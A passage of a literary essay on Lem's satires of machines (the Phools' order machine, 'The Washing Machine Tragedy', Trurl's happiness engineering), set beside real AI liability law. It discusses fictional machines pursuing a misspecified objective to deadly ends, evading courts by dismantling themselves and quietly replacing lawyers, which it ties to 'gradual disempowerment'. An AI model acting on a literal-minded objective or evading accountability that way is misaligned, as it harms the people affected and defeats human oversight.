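The third clue is the palace. While Lem was writing, the Palace of Culture and Science, a huge Soviet-style tower, was going up in Warsaw. Wołk quotes the passage about the machine's heaps of marble, granite, gold and jasper, and sets the Russian name of the Warsaw building beside it. Lem calls his palace a *dworzec* rather than a *pałac*, the ordinary Polish word, which helps Wołk's case. *Dworzec* now usually means a railway station, but it sounds like *dvorets*, the Russian word for a palace. However, dazzling palaces that swallow visitors are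 also common in fairy tales.

His arguments from dates are weaker. He finds it significant that the book went to the typesetters almost exactly a year after Stalin's funeral, but a publisher's timetable could easily produce that. He also suggests that Lem numbered the magazine version the Twenty-third Voyage to match the year 1953 and so hint that it was topical, but the book also had a Twenty-sixth Voyage, whose number has no such match.

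The machine's rude initials do not favour any of the readings, because one can call any ruler an arse.

Wołk makes a stronger case with the Russian satirist Saltykov-Shchedrin, whose fictional chronicler Lem lists among Tichy's forerunners. By 1954 the authorities approved of his *The History of a Town* as a progressive attack on the tsars. The book is also full of officials with schemes for improving government, one of whom starts from the principle that an inhabitant is always guilty of something. Wołk reads the reference as a hint that readers may look for politics in the voyages, and it was a very safe one because the censors had passed the book.

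Part of his case is openly conjecture. He says that readers in 1954 *probably* favoured a political interpretation, and that one can guess how the story sounded to them and what they thought when Tichy said he was not a Phool. He cites no letters, diaries or reviews from the time. He may well be right, but his evidence shows only what a reader could have found in the story, not how many did.

The Stalinist reading also fails to explain much of the story. Poland in 1953 had no workers starving because machines had replaced them, and no factory owners refusing to share the profits. Above all, the Phools' supreme law forbids anybody to order anyone to do anything, which is a strange way to portray a state that constantly gave orders. Wołk offers a partial answer in his comments on the Thirteenth Voyage, where the police forces have names like "Free Fishery". He sees such names as an example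 of how totalitarian systems twist words, and the name *Voluntary* Universalizer of Absolute Order could be the same kind of joke.

Jarzębski does not search the tale for clues. He thinks a later reader, who knows what Lem went on to write, will tend to see it as a text of the thaw. He reads it as an attack on any ideology that tries to arrange people's lives from above, with no regard for the complexity of society or the simplest moral rules. I think this describes the second half very well. It fits the first half badly, because there the council spends a year refusing to arrange anything, and people starve as a result.

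### The machine as the target

Jarzębski describes the Phools as submitting to a "machine-like", impersonal idea of absolute order, and he puts the word for "machine-like" in quotation marks. He treats the machine as a symbol of an ideology. A reader could also take it literally, as a machine with a badly chosen objective.

The text supports reading the machine itself as the target better than one might expect of a story from 1953. The story mentions no interests of the machine's own, and the machine favours nobody. Dictators and capitalists generally spare themselves, but the machine processes its inventor early on and then starts on the people who appointed it. Its complaints about living bodies seem sincere, and it even wants to improve the god. Lem had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* by then, so he had reason to think about machines that steer things.

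Published defences of this reading are scarce. Glenn Russell, in an undated reader review on the website The StoryGraph, draws two lessons from the tale: the danger of unswerving belief in an economic or political system, and the danger of naively handing power to artificial intelligence. He connects the second to Stephen Hawking's warning about machines that redesign themselves until they are far more intelligent than we are. That warning fits the tale poorly, because the order machine never improves itself. It does what it was built for from the first week, using little more than catering and a grasp of the law.

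Academic writers on Lem and AI have looked at other books. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, use *The Cyberiad* to picture societies that run on AI. The blurb of the English edition, reproduced by PaperBackSwap, calls the Phools' ruler "a ruthless Machine", but the moral it gives is that people are the same everywhere. None of these sources presents the tale as an early case of a badly specified objective. That interpretation seems to come from reading Lem after Wiener's 1960 article, or after more recent worries about AI, and it has no long critical tradition.

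This reading may still be correct, and it does not exclude the political readings. Wołk quotes Mojsak, who explains that Polish writers of the later 1950s and 1960s, including Lem, produced so much grotesque satire about reason because they had lived inside a perfectly coherent, closed system that pushed its own starting assumptions to the point of caricature. That description would fit both Stalinism and the order machine.

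### If the Phools had shared the factories

One way to compare the readings is to imagine that the Phools had taken Tichy's advice before the crisis and the New Machines belonged to everybody. Nobody would have starved, the warehouses would not have burst, and there would have been no riots. Without riots to frighten it, the council would probably never have sent for the inventor, so the discs would never have appeared. This strongly supports the censors' reading.

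But if the Phools shared the factories and somebody still told the machine to impose absolute order, the limbs of well-fed citizens would be just as untidy by its standard. Fewer citizens would come for free meals, but pilgrims had come from all over the planet to admire the palace before anyone handed out food. The priests and owners were never hungry, yet they destroyed each other in one night. Common ownership would remove the Phools' motive for building the machine but would not protect them once it was running.

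Polish readers were well placed to notice this. Their state had already applied Tichy's remedy by nationalizing industry, yet their government still wanted a perfect order and rewarded informers. If Lem did intend a message for them, the remedy may have been part of it. Soon afterward, in the Thirteenth Voyage, he wrote about a planet where people have achieved uniformity without a governing machine.

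### If the machine had another goal

Suppose the owners had stayed in charge but the council had asked the machine to empty the warehouses instead. It would have finished in a week, once the automata had bought everything, and there would be no palace and no discs. The workers would still starve to death outside factories running at full capacity, even though the machine had a clear, limited objective and had carried it out to the owners' delight.

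The council wanted the workers to stop threatening the owners, and it wanted the owners to keep everything. A machine that understood these aims exactly and served them faithfully might have found a gentler method than armed guards, perhaps a distraction, but it would have had no reason to feed anyone more than it took to keep the crowd quiet. The council could have followed Wiener's advice to give a machine only "the purpose which we really desire" and still killed a great many people, because the workers had no part in deciding what "we" desire.

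A machine built to keep everyone fed would have done much better, at least if its makers had prevented it from meeting that goal by getting rid of the people. But the council, which had already refused the workers a share of the profits, would never have ordered such a machine. So anyone who blames the badly specified objective still has to explain why the council chose it, and the explanation is mostly about property and power.

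## The Washing Machine Tragedy: competing manufacturers, independent appliances and the law

Unlike the Phools' council, which knowingly ordered a ruler, people in "The Washing Machine Tragedy" want only better washing machines, yet the machines end up in organized crime, on the stock exchange and in the US Senate. Telltale Books traces the story to a 1963 collection, *Noc księżycowa* ("Moonlit Night"). Ijon Tichy narrates again, but he learns most of the story from the newspapers and takes no part until the last scene.

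The rival manufacturers are called Nuddlegg and Snodgrass in the Polish original. The Hungarian translation, *Mosógéptragédia*, keeps both names, while the English one changes Nuddlegg to Newton.

### How a washer stops washing

Tichy thinks Nuddlegg started it, with washers that sort the whites from the colours, iron and darn them, embroider the owner's monogram and sew improving mottoes onto towels. *Competition* (2008), a blog post of the English version's opening, gives one motto as "The early robot catches the oilcan". Snodgrass responds with a washer that composes four-line verses for the embroidery, to suit the customer's level of culture. Nuddlegg's next model embroiders sonnets, and Snodgrass's keeps the family talking during breaks in the television programme.

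Nuddlegg tries to stop the race. He takes out full-page advertisements showing a leering washer with bulging eyes. In the caption, he asks whether people want a machine cleverer than themselves, and answers that of course they do not. Snodgrass ignores him. His model for the following quarter washes, knits and chats, does the children's homework, makes economic forecasts for the family and interprets dreams in Freudian terms. Nuddlegg gives in and launches the Superbard, which recites poetry in a beautiful alto voice, sings lullabies, puts babies on the potty and gives ladies exquisite compliments.

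Snodgrass then brings out a washer that gives lectures, with the slogan that it will make an Einstein of its owner, but hardly anybody wants one. By the end of the quarter his sales have dropped by 35 per cent, and his spies report that Nuddlegg is preparing a washer that dances. Facing ruin, Snodgrass pays 350,000 dollars for the necessary rights and builds a platinum-blonde washer for bachelors in the shape of the sex symbol Mayne Jansfield, and a dark-haired one modelled on Phirley McPhaine. His sales rise by 87 per cent. If that is measured from the low point, they end up about 22 per cent above their original level.

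Nuddlegg appeals to Congress, the public, the Daughters of the Revolution and a league of virgins and matrons. Meanwhile Snodgrass keeps filling the shops with more and more attractive washers of both sexes. In the end Nuddlegg surrenders again and builds washers to order from photographs customers send in.

The machines gradually lose their washing function. Conversation is the first major feature unrelated to laundry, but the model that does homework still washes clothes. When Tichy lists the Superbard's talents, he doesn't mention laundering. Mayne and Phirley have little room left for laundry. Firms that still make ordinary washing equipment complain in their advertisements that such a machine holds barely a dozen handkerchiefs or one pillowcase, because machinery unrelated to washing fills the rest of it. The complaint is accurate but doesn't affect sales.

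Lem names no model or invention that marks the point at which the machines begin to act for themselves. While the firms are fighting, Tichy notices that the products have developed harmful tendencies. Some lead rich young people astray or teach children to swear, and others help husbands and wives to cheat, though at this stage a human customer is usually involved. A few lines later, washers capable of spontaneous action are secretly making crooked deals with gangsters, and their owners are in terrible trouble. Lem does not explain the change, but the list of features makes it fairly believable, because a machine that can judge a stranger's education, flatter him, forecast his finances and analyze his dreams already has most of the skills a swindler needs.

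### Nobody gives a bad order

In the two tales discussed so far, a machine carries out a stated objective in a way that nobody wanted. In "The Washing Machine Tragedy," Nuddlegg and Snodgrass want their washers to sell, and they do. The trouble comes from competition, as each firm's sensible move forces the other to respond.

An example with invented numbers shows why Nuddlegg could not stop the race alone. Suppose each firm earns 10 a quarter if neither adds a new feature. If only one adds it, that firm earns 14 and its rival 5. If both add it, they share the customers as before but have both paid for development, so each earns 8.

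| Snodgrass's profit, then Nuddlegg's | Nuddlegg holds back | Nuddlegg adds the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Snodgrass holds back | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| Snodgrass adds the feature | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

Snodgrass does better by adding the feature whatever Nuddlegg does, since 14 is more than 10 and 8 is more than 5. The same is true of Nuddlegg, so both add it and earn less than if neither had. Next quarter the feature is standard, and they face the same choice about a new one. Nuddlegg tries to get back to the top left corner by shaming the customers in his advertisement, but he fails because Snodgrass has no reason to join him there.

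The story does not fit this table perfectly, because Lem's firms do rather well. Nuddlegg's business later flourishes, and the fashion for beautiful washers even draws people away from their televisions. The table also leaves out the people who lose most, such as the children who learn to swear and anyone in the street when the gangs open fire. A deal between the firms to share a steady profit would have helped these people only by accident.

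The story's literal-minded optimization is found more in the firms than in the washers. Each firm pursues sales as far as it can. Sales were once a decent sign that a washer washed well, but they keep rising after the machines stop washing. Nobody deceives the buyers, since a bachelor who orders a Mayne Jansfield presumably knows what he is getting.

Competition explains why the washers became clever so fast and why neither manufacturer could stop improving them, but it does not really explain why clever washers turn to crime. A monopolist might have been content to sell washers that added monograms, but any thinking washers he sold for some other reason would have had the same abilities. Lem seems to blame the influence of humans. Tichy reports that, according to sociologists, most kitchen robots gave in to the temptations of human life and adapted to the civilization they found.

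The big manufacturers, who had failed to agree while the harm fell on other people, finally cooperate once and make things worse. The robots start to reproduce, which the makers apparently had not foreseen when improving them, and neither of the gadgets they sell to prevent it works. Several large firms therefore secretly agree to restrict the supply of spare parts. Soon endless queues of crippled, stuttering and paralysed washers form outside the warehouses whenever a delivery arrives. Peaceful kitchen robots no longer dare to go out after dark, because others will take them apart on the pavement for their parts. Illegal factories spring up, partly with money from the washers' own associations, and the washers besiege Congress to demand that it enforce antitrust law against the manufacturers, whose agreement is a cartel.

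Lem returned to this mechanism in *Peace on Earth* (1987), a Tichy novel in which the great powers have moved their arms race to the Moon. Each has a sector there in which machines design and test weapons, and the powers have agreed not to look. Unlike the washing machines, which had to please someone at every step, these weapons only have to beat other weapons. Each government's reasoning is as sound as Snodgrass's, because it cannot risk falling behind and would rather not compete on its own territory. Tichy goes to find out what has developed. He strays onto a range where robots are trying out new weapons and comes home with the connection between the two halves of his brain cut, so that his left hand punches him in the eye. He also brings back lunar dust, a product of the competition that no government had ordered, and it wrecks the computers on Earth.

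### Thirteen names on one act

Congress decides to intervene in the chaos of free competition, but it deliberates so long that new products appear before it acts. One is the armoured Shotomatic, a washer supposedly meant for children playing at Indians, which after a small adjustment can fire continuously and destroy any target. Two gangs then fight a street battle, the Empire State Building blows up, and the gangs lose more than 120 heavily armed kitchen machines between them.

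Only then does Senator Mac Flacon's act come into force. Every later amendment adds its sponsors' names to the title.

| Names added | What the law now provides | How somebody gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Flacon | Owners do not answer for crimes that their intelligent appliances commit without their knowledge and consent | Owners make secret agreements with their washers and plead ignorance in court |
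| Glumbkin | The appliance itself gets limited legal personality, mainly in criminal law, with sentences of 5 to 250 years of forced washing or floor polishing, loss of oil, or a short circuit | Humperlson takes his washer apart before its trial for robbery, and the court gets a heap of wire and coils |
| Ramphorney | Altering an electronic brain becomes a crime once proceedings against it have begun | Hindendrupl's washer, which put on his suit and swindled women by promising marriage, takes itself apart in front of the detectives and so forgets what it did |
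| Hmurling and Piaffka | An electronic brain that dismantles itself to escape the law goes for scrap | Accomplices buy the scrap and rebuild the machine |

The sponsors of each amendment respond only to the last trick. A committee does approve a clause against resurrection, but Senator Guggenshyne blocks it, and soon afterwards people discover that he is a washing machine. After that, it becomes customary to tap members of Congress with a two-and-a-half-pound iron hammer before each session.

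Mac Flacon's original act probably does the most damage. Until then the courts could presumably hold the owner responsible. Once he can plead ignorance, only the washer is left to prosecute, so Congress gives it enough legal standing to go on trial. Most of the later absurdities follow from that. The Phools' council similarly decided that the order machine bore all the blame, although it had no intention of punishing the machine.

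The Murderson case shows how much a washing machine can do with its legal standing as a defendant. Murderson's washer rips his shirts, jams the neighbourhood's radios with its whistling, makes indecent proposals to the old and the young, and telephones people in its owner's name to get money out of them. In court it produces a certificate from an electrical engineer stating that it has fits of insanity in which it believes it is human. The court's experts agree, and it goes free. It immediately draws a Luger and shoots dead the assistant prosecutor who had asked for a short circuit. The police arrest it again, and it gets out on bail. Nobody can prosecute it, because the court has found it insane, and nobody can commit it to an asylum, because there are none for washing machines. An amendment that adds two more names to the act then creates special institutions for them.

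By that time the case has made insane machines very popular. Some firms start building deliberately defective appliances, beginning with the Sadomat and the Masomat, and Nuddlegg brings out a universal model for both tastes, with an attachment for pyromaniacs. The law now drives the market, and manufacturers sell the excuse it gives machines as another feature.

Sane washers discover that legal persons have constitutional rights too. They found a league for electronic equality and hold a Miss Washing Machine Universe contest. Nuddlegg, as a progressive employer, gives washers 30 per cent of the seats on his supervisory board and lets them speak, but not vote, at shareholders' meetings. Congress tries to take back some of their rights. One legislator stops intelligent appliances from owning real estate, and another denies them copyright in works of art, so the more creative washers pay less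 talented human writers a small fee to publish their novels.

The final version of the act, which has thirteen names in its title, declares that an intelligent appliance cannot own itself, that it belongs to whoever bought or built it, and that its offspring belong to its parents' owners. Everyone knows that the richer electronic brains, which made their money on the stock exchange or in shadier ways, still operate behind companies whose members are nominally human, though people generally think the act covers every possibility. Many people earn a living by renting out their legal personality, and others work for the electronic millionaires as valets, bookkeepers and even washerwomen.

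### The case of Katody Mattrass

Unlike the washing machines, Katody Mattrass starts out as a man. He is a self-taught philosopher who teaches that the Creator made humanity as scaffolding for building electronic brains, and that humanity's continued existence since then has been a misunderstanding. His followers found a monastic order that shelters robots in trouble. Mattrass wants to free the robots completely, so after consulting several distinguished lawyers he buys a spaceship and flies to the Crab Nebula.

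Two years later a police patrol finds an object there, 520 miles by 80 by 37, doing the breaststroke. It has a head, arms and legs, and it waves. It explains over the radio, in chorus, that it used to be Mattrass and has turned itself into robots, partly using local materials. It says it will go on multiplying slowly and would like to be left alone. The patrol commander hides behind a cloud of meteors and sees the giant break up into pieces about the size of a person, which then join to form a small planet. He asks whether it is a robot or a man. It answers that it is not a robot, because it comes from a man, and not a man, because it has rebuilt itself into a robot.

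The State Department wants to stop this but needs a legal name for its action. The law counts heavenly bodies as real estate, even though they move, and nobody knows whether the police can arrest a planet. The Department decides to treat the case as a suicide. By turning himself into robots, Mattrass destroyed his living body, which is not a crime. The robots that continue him were his property, and since he left no heirs, they now belong to the Treasury. A bailiff sets off for the nebula to seize whatever he finds.

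Mattrass's lawyer appeals. He argues that if the robots continue Mattrass, then Mattrass still exists and did not kill himself. The robots would then be his body, and the state cannot seize parts of a man's body, whether gold teeth or robots. The Department replies that nobody can consist of lifeless parts. The lawyer gets Harvard's best physicists to certify that all living things consist of atoms, which are lifeless.

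The Department tries again, calling the robots Mattrass's "products". The lawyer files a declaration that they are his children. The Department demands the adoption papers, which is a trap, since the law forbids adopting robots. The lawyer says he means natural fatherhood. When the Department points out that a child also needs a mother, he submits a statement from an electrical engineer, Melania Fortinbrass, that she and Mattrass brought the robots into the world in close collaboration.

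By now the Department has to explain how making a child differs from programming a robot. It publishes an illustrated manual, but the lawyer objects that the main author, who is 89, has probably forgotten the decisive details. It collects sworn statements from many parents, but the statements conflict. It considers challenging the material the children came from, but hastily drops the idea after the lawyer starts a rumour that Mattrass has ordered 450,000 tons of veal. An appeal to the Bible also fails, because God made Eve from one part of a body, by an unusual method, and nobody calls her a robot.

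Finally the Department charges Mattrass under the Mac Flacon Act, as a robot or robots in unlawful possession of a planet. His lawyer takes the whole file to the Supreme Court and points out that, according to the Department's own papers, Mattrass is at once his own father, his own son and a heavenly body, and that the planet he is accused of possessing illegally is himself.

The Department's lawyers understand that Mattrass wants to create a precedent, and that if he succeeds nobody can predict what will follow. But every legal category they try was made for something else. Property law requires an owner and a thing, and family law requires two parents and a birth. Each category fits one feature of Mattrass, but using it forces the Department to concede something that his lawyer can use under the next.

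Tichy then attends a special meeting of the bar, which must decide whether Mattrass is a man, a robot, a state, a planet, children, a gang, a conspiracy, a demonstration or an insurrection. If he is only a crowd of robots, for instance, the rules on blocking public roads apply and international law does not. Professor Pingerling argues that Mattrass has founded a state if he was sane when he turned himself into robots. An old man shouts that the founder's sanity is irrelevant, since citizens have often recognized leaders who were out of their minds. He then argues that police may arrest a person on a planet or aboard a ship, and that since this planet is the person, in law there is nothing there. Another speaker counts about 300,000 copies of one man. Only one lawyer, Wurpl, tries to compromise, and he outrages everybody by suggesting that Mattrass is sometimes a planet, sometimes a robot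 and sometimes nothing at all.

After hours of speeches, somebody shouts that electronic brains are in the hall disguised as lawyers, and that they are obviously biased. The chairman walks along the rows with a compass and throws out everyone who makes the needle move. Tichy avoids expulsion only by getting rid of his penknife, can opener and garter clips. Later an X-ray machine finds lawyers made of plastic, nylon and straw. Eventually only Tichy and the chairman remain. Tichy takes the compass, finds that it points at the chairman, and throws him out too. He wanders among the abandoned briefcases and bowler hats, sees nothing more to do there, and goes home.

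The bar never settles what Mattrass is. The joke also undoes part of the earlier argument, because nobody could tell the machines from the lawyers by their reasoning. Some of the machines had even argued that Mattrass did not exist, so they were hardly united. They seem to have replaced the lawyers one by one, without anybody keeping count, and nothing in the scene shows that they plotted to take over the profession. Researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" worry about a similar gradual replacement today.

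### Could the washer pay?

Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, argues that science fiction should not guide legal analysis, because it gives no more accurate estimate of what technology will do. He is answering Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who argued in 1981 that lawyers should consider everything, since nobody can tell in advance what is impossible, and that science fiction helps to outline the problem. The washing-machine story is certainly useless as a forecast, but its legal half is mostly about drafting, and a bad statute can be compared with real ones even if the Shotomatic is implausible.

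The American law professor Leon Wein (1992) also begins *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* with a washing machine, one that swallows a student's quarters. He collects cases of people at the mercy of automatic equipment. In one, a Mr Stagg paid 608 dollars into a cash machine and got a receipt with the wrong month. When he complained about the resulting overdraft, the bank accused him of theft, and he spent two days in jail. In all these cases the victim looks for the human behind the machine. Wein argues that this will not always work, and that the law should hold some machines liable separately from their owners.

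His reason is that a machine may do something that would count as careless in a person even though its designer was not careless. Wein mentions a neural network that detected 97.2 per cent of heart attacks among emergency patients, while doctors detected 77.7 per cent. At those rates, doctors would miss about 22 of every 100 patients with heart attacks, and the network about 3. Switching to the network is plainly right, but those three may include somebody whom a doctor would have caught, and it is hard to name a person who wronged that patient.

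Wein finds many precedents for blaming things. Under early Roman law, a master whose slave had injured somebody handed the slave over to the victim. English law required any object that caused a death to be forfeited to the Crown, and a locomotive was forfeited as late as 1842. Admiralty courts still treat the vessel as the offender. Wein borrows the philosopher John Dewey's definition of a legal person as whatever bears rights and duties, with no underlying essence. A machine could then have duties without rights, which would make it an "incomplete" legal person.

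This is very close to the Glumbkin amendment, and Lem's story suggests two objections to it. One is that duties may not stay separate from rights. Wein himself quotes Dewey's account of how American judges reasoned that corporations, though artificial, were persons and so had the natural rights of any other person. Lem's washers likewise move from standing trial to the equality league. Wein thinks the law is unlikely to give machines rights until they seem much more like people, and he may be right about cash machines. He also describes a Japanese factory where the union demanded that the robots join and the managers offered to pay their dues. The Labour Ministry ruled that robots could not be members.

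The other objection, about money, seems to me much stronger. Wein proposes that courts might treat some machines as independent contractors, "even in cases where such a characterization insulates the human principal from liability". That would have benefited Mac Flacon's owners. A human contractor usually has savings or insurance, so a victim who cannot sue the client can still collect something, but a defibrillator has neither. Wein explains elsewhere in the article that courts make employers pay for their employees' mistakes so that victims do not have to depend on people who cannot afford to compensate them, which is a reason to reject his own proposal.

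The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) showed more awareness of this problem. Despite Bertolini's warning, the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek. It is famous for one of the options it asked the European Commission to study, a legal status under which the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The same list included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. An electronic person with a fund behind it could pay for the damage it caused. Parliament was considering this status for the long run, and insisted that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

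Another option, which might limit the liability of makers and owners who paid into a compensation fund, is closer to Mac Flacon than electronic personality is. They would at least have to pay for their protection, which Lem's owners got for nothing. But if the contribution were too small, the owner of a dangerous machine would still have little reason to supervise it.

The European Parliament soon cooled towards the idea. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they do is "nearly always" the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It said that where nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, the people who create, maintain or control the risk should be liable. Parliament passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. A committee-stage text in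 *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, on the tracking site Parltrack, has "always" instead of "nearly always". The final wording allows for a case like Mattrass's, though Parliament proposed no special rule for it.

### What the statutes now cover

Neither resolution was binding. The debate led to the EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old directive, from 1985. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs inside an appliance or on its own. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and may presume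 a defect if the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove one.

Several of the evasions in Lem's story would fail under these rules. Humperlson could not protect anyone by taking the washer apart, because the manufacturer could still be sued. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, which would probably include accomplices who rebuilt a machine from scrap. A company could not escape liability by arguing that the system kept learning after the sale, because courts must consider that ability when deciding whether the product is defective.

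The directive does much less about the washers' other activities. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, so it would not help the people whom Murderson's washer cheated over the telephone. They would have to sue for negligence under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such victims therefore still depend on national rules, which differ between member states and often impose a heavy burden of proof.

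American states have been more interested in personhood, and some have ruled it out for artificial intelligence in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, and also excluded animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather, astronomical objects and several other things. Most of that list seems to be aimed at campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes, but it would exclude Mattrass both as an artificial intelligence and as an astronomical object. House Bill 469, which an Ohio legislator introduced in 2025, is closer to the thirteen-name act. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property and serving as company directors.

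Denying machines legal personhood does not settle who is liable for the harm they cause. California addresses that question more directly in Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still show that the defendant did something wrong, but the rule is almost exactly the reverse of the Mac Flacon Act.

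These laws address the legal half of Lem's story better than the commercial half. They mostly hold a human or a company responsible, and the lawmakers who considered holding the machine responsible instead decided against it. But product liability deals with products that fail, and Nuddlegg's and Snodgrass's best sellers work as advertised. A court could do something about a Shotomatic that fires by itself. It would have trouble finding a defect in a washer that flatters its owner and has no room for his shirts, because he chose it from a photograph.

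Lem's richest washers get around their lack of legal personality by renting it from people, and the state laws on personhood also leave this route open. Software can act through a company, which is already a legal person, if the company's human director signs whatever the software proposes.

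## Trurl's attempts to build a happy society

In "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", Trurl, the robot engineer whose machine nearly emptied the universe, wants to make everybody happy and treats this as an engineering problem. Nuddlegg and Snodgrass, by contrast, only wanted to sell washing machines. Trurl is more skilled than the Phools' inventor and, unlike the Phools' council, has no property to protect, so greed does not explain why he fails.

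English readers of *The Cyberiad* may not know the story. According to the website of an illustrated edition, Lem's *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness* (1973), Polish editions of *The Cyberiad* have included it since 1972, but the 1974 English edition left it out.

*In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, included in the anthology *View from Another Shore*, begins with Trurl, in low spirits, visiting his friend Klapaucius one evening. Looking back over their career, Trurl thinks that making peace between kingdoms, teaching monarchs to use power properly and beating tyrants and bandits served only their own glory. In the story's opening pages, their solutions are described as "makeshift, stopgap, jury-rigged" and as never having produced a state of Absolute Happiness.

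Klapaucius says any talk of programming happiness fills him with foreboding. An engineer can ease some of the cares of life, see that justice is done, rekindle dying suns and oil the social machinery, but "by no machinery known create happiness". He reminds Trurl of Bonhomius, a hermit who tried to make the whole cosmos happy with a drug and came to a pitiful end. He thinks a wise man should be content to hope for happiness on a quiet evening.

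Klapaucius allows only particular jobs that somebody can finish and check, such as relighting a sun. Trurl despises these jobs because they are partial. He wants something "Absolute", the word the Phools' council attached to order. Klapaucius's case against engineering happiness rests on one bad precedent and a general feeling, which don't prove it impossible. Trurl sets out to show him he is wrong.

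### A creature that enjoys everything

Trurl's first attempt gives the story its Polish title, "Kobyszczę". In *Co widział Stanisław L* (2017), an interview in the Polish Academy of Sciences' magazine *Academia*, Jarzębski explains that the word is made from pieces of *Kontemplator Bytu Szczęsny*, roughly "Happy Contemplator of Being". The contemplator takes delight in whatever it perceives.

If the objective is a happy being, Trurl succeeds on his first try. The contemplator really is happy, and nothing that happens to it can spoil its mood. Klapaucius is understandably unimpressed. A creature that enjoys everything would enjoy watching somebody drown as much as watching him climb out of the water, so it would have no reason to throw him a rope. In people, pleasure usually has some connection with how things are going, which is part of the reason anyone cares about it. Trurl has removed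 that connection because it would let bad events make the creature unhappy.

A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, could still defend the contemplator. In *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On Two Objections to Hedonism"), the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discusses the old complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for swine because it gives all pleasures the same moral value. She thinks the objections she discusses rest largely on moral intuitions that are unjustified or easy to undermine. Following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, she also suggests that people dislike hedonism partly because they confuse it with selfishness. Someone who reasons this way might say that the contemplator is merely odd, and that one more happy creature makes the world slightly better.

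The opposite view is that people want things other than happiness. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls an argument with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that real discovery could not compete, and was surprised that Yudkowsky still refused. Yudkowsky wanted to make a real discovery, and the joy was only part of the reason. Trurl's contemplator is like someone who has taken such a pill for every activity.

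De Lazari-Radek could reply that Yudkowsky's refusal is itself one of those intuitions. The two sides agree about what the contemplator feels but disagree about whether anything is missing, and Trurl cannot settle that by building a better contemplator.

### The joy of taking out a nail

Trurl decides he must measure happiness before he can manufacture it properly, so he invents a unit, the hed. One hed is the joy a person feels when, after walking exactly four miles with a nail in his boot, he has the nail taken out. Trurl then expresses the hed in centimetres, grams and seconds so that he can calculate with it.

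The hed, Trurl's unit of happiness, is a good joke about scientific precision. It measures relief, since the walker who takes the nail out of his boot is no better off than he was before he put the boot on. Gräfrath (2003), in *Futurologie und Pessimismus*, argues that Lem was a follower of the German pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer, even though readers expect science fiction to offer either cops and robbers in space or a naive faith that salvation lies among the stars. Schopenhauer held that happiness is negative, the stopping of some want or pain, with boredom soon to follow. A unit of happiness based on removing a nail fits that view well.

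An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when somebody tries to produce as many heds as possible. In an ordinary town, each person has 5 heds of pleasure a day and 2 of pain. In a second society of the same size, everybody walks for twelve hours a day at three miles an hour with a nail in one boot, stopping every four miles to pull it out, enjoy the moment and put it back. Each walker covers 36 miles and stops nine times, which gives him 9 heds of pleasure. If every four miles on the nail also causes 2 heds of pain, he suffers 18. In a third society, also the same size, Trurl's contemplators face a blank wall. Each glances at it once a second, day and night, and gets one hed per glance, or 86,400 a day.

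| 1,000 members | Pleasure each | Pain each | Total, pleasure only | Total, pain subtracted | What they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary town | 5 | 2 | 5,000 | 3,000 | Friends, work, dinner, quarrels |
| Nail walkers | 9 | 18 | 9,000 | −9,000 | Sore feet |
| Contemplators | 86,400 | 0 | 86,400,000 | 86,400,000 | A wall |

If Trurl counts only pleasure, the nail walkers outscore the town, and handing out nails would raise the score. Subtracting pain corrects that mistake, but the contemplators still far outscore the town. Even if their pleasure were cut to a thousandth of a hed per glance, each contemplator would score 86.4 a day, almost 29 times as much as a townsman.

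Trurl could give the contemplators a library, friends and a view of the sea without changing their score, because they already like the wall as much as they could like anything. Somebody who builds to maximize heds therefore has no reason to include these things, and has a reason to leave them out if they cost money. The measure may work for the town, where pleasures mostly come from friends and dinners, but it stops being useful when Trurl can build the creatures whose happiness it measures.

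Lem had already made fun of such units in *The Cyberiad*. In the Fourth Sally, a prince falls in love with a rival monarch's daughter, and Trurl tries to cure him with a "femfatalatron", which exposes him to the charms of all the women in the universe at once. The cure fails because the prince's love is stronger than all the machine's "megamors and kilocuddles". Rothfork (1977) reads this in *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction* as the traditional humanist point that love is more than a physiological quantity. That may be true, but the failure of one machine does not prove it, since a bigger femfatalatron might have worked. The contemplators are more troubling because the machine works and the numbers are right.

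### Societies under the microscope

Having made only a single blissful creature, not a society, Trurl next breeds whole civilizations, small enough to live under a microscope and quick enough for him to watch their entire history. He designs each one differently, but all of them go wrong, some by tearing themselves apart and others by sinking into a contented stupor.

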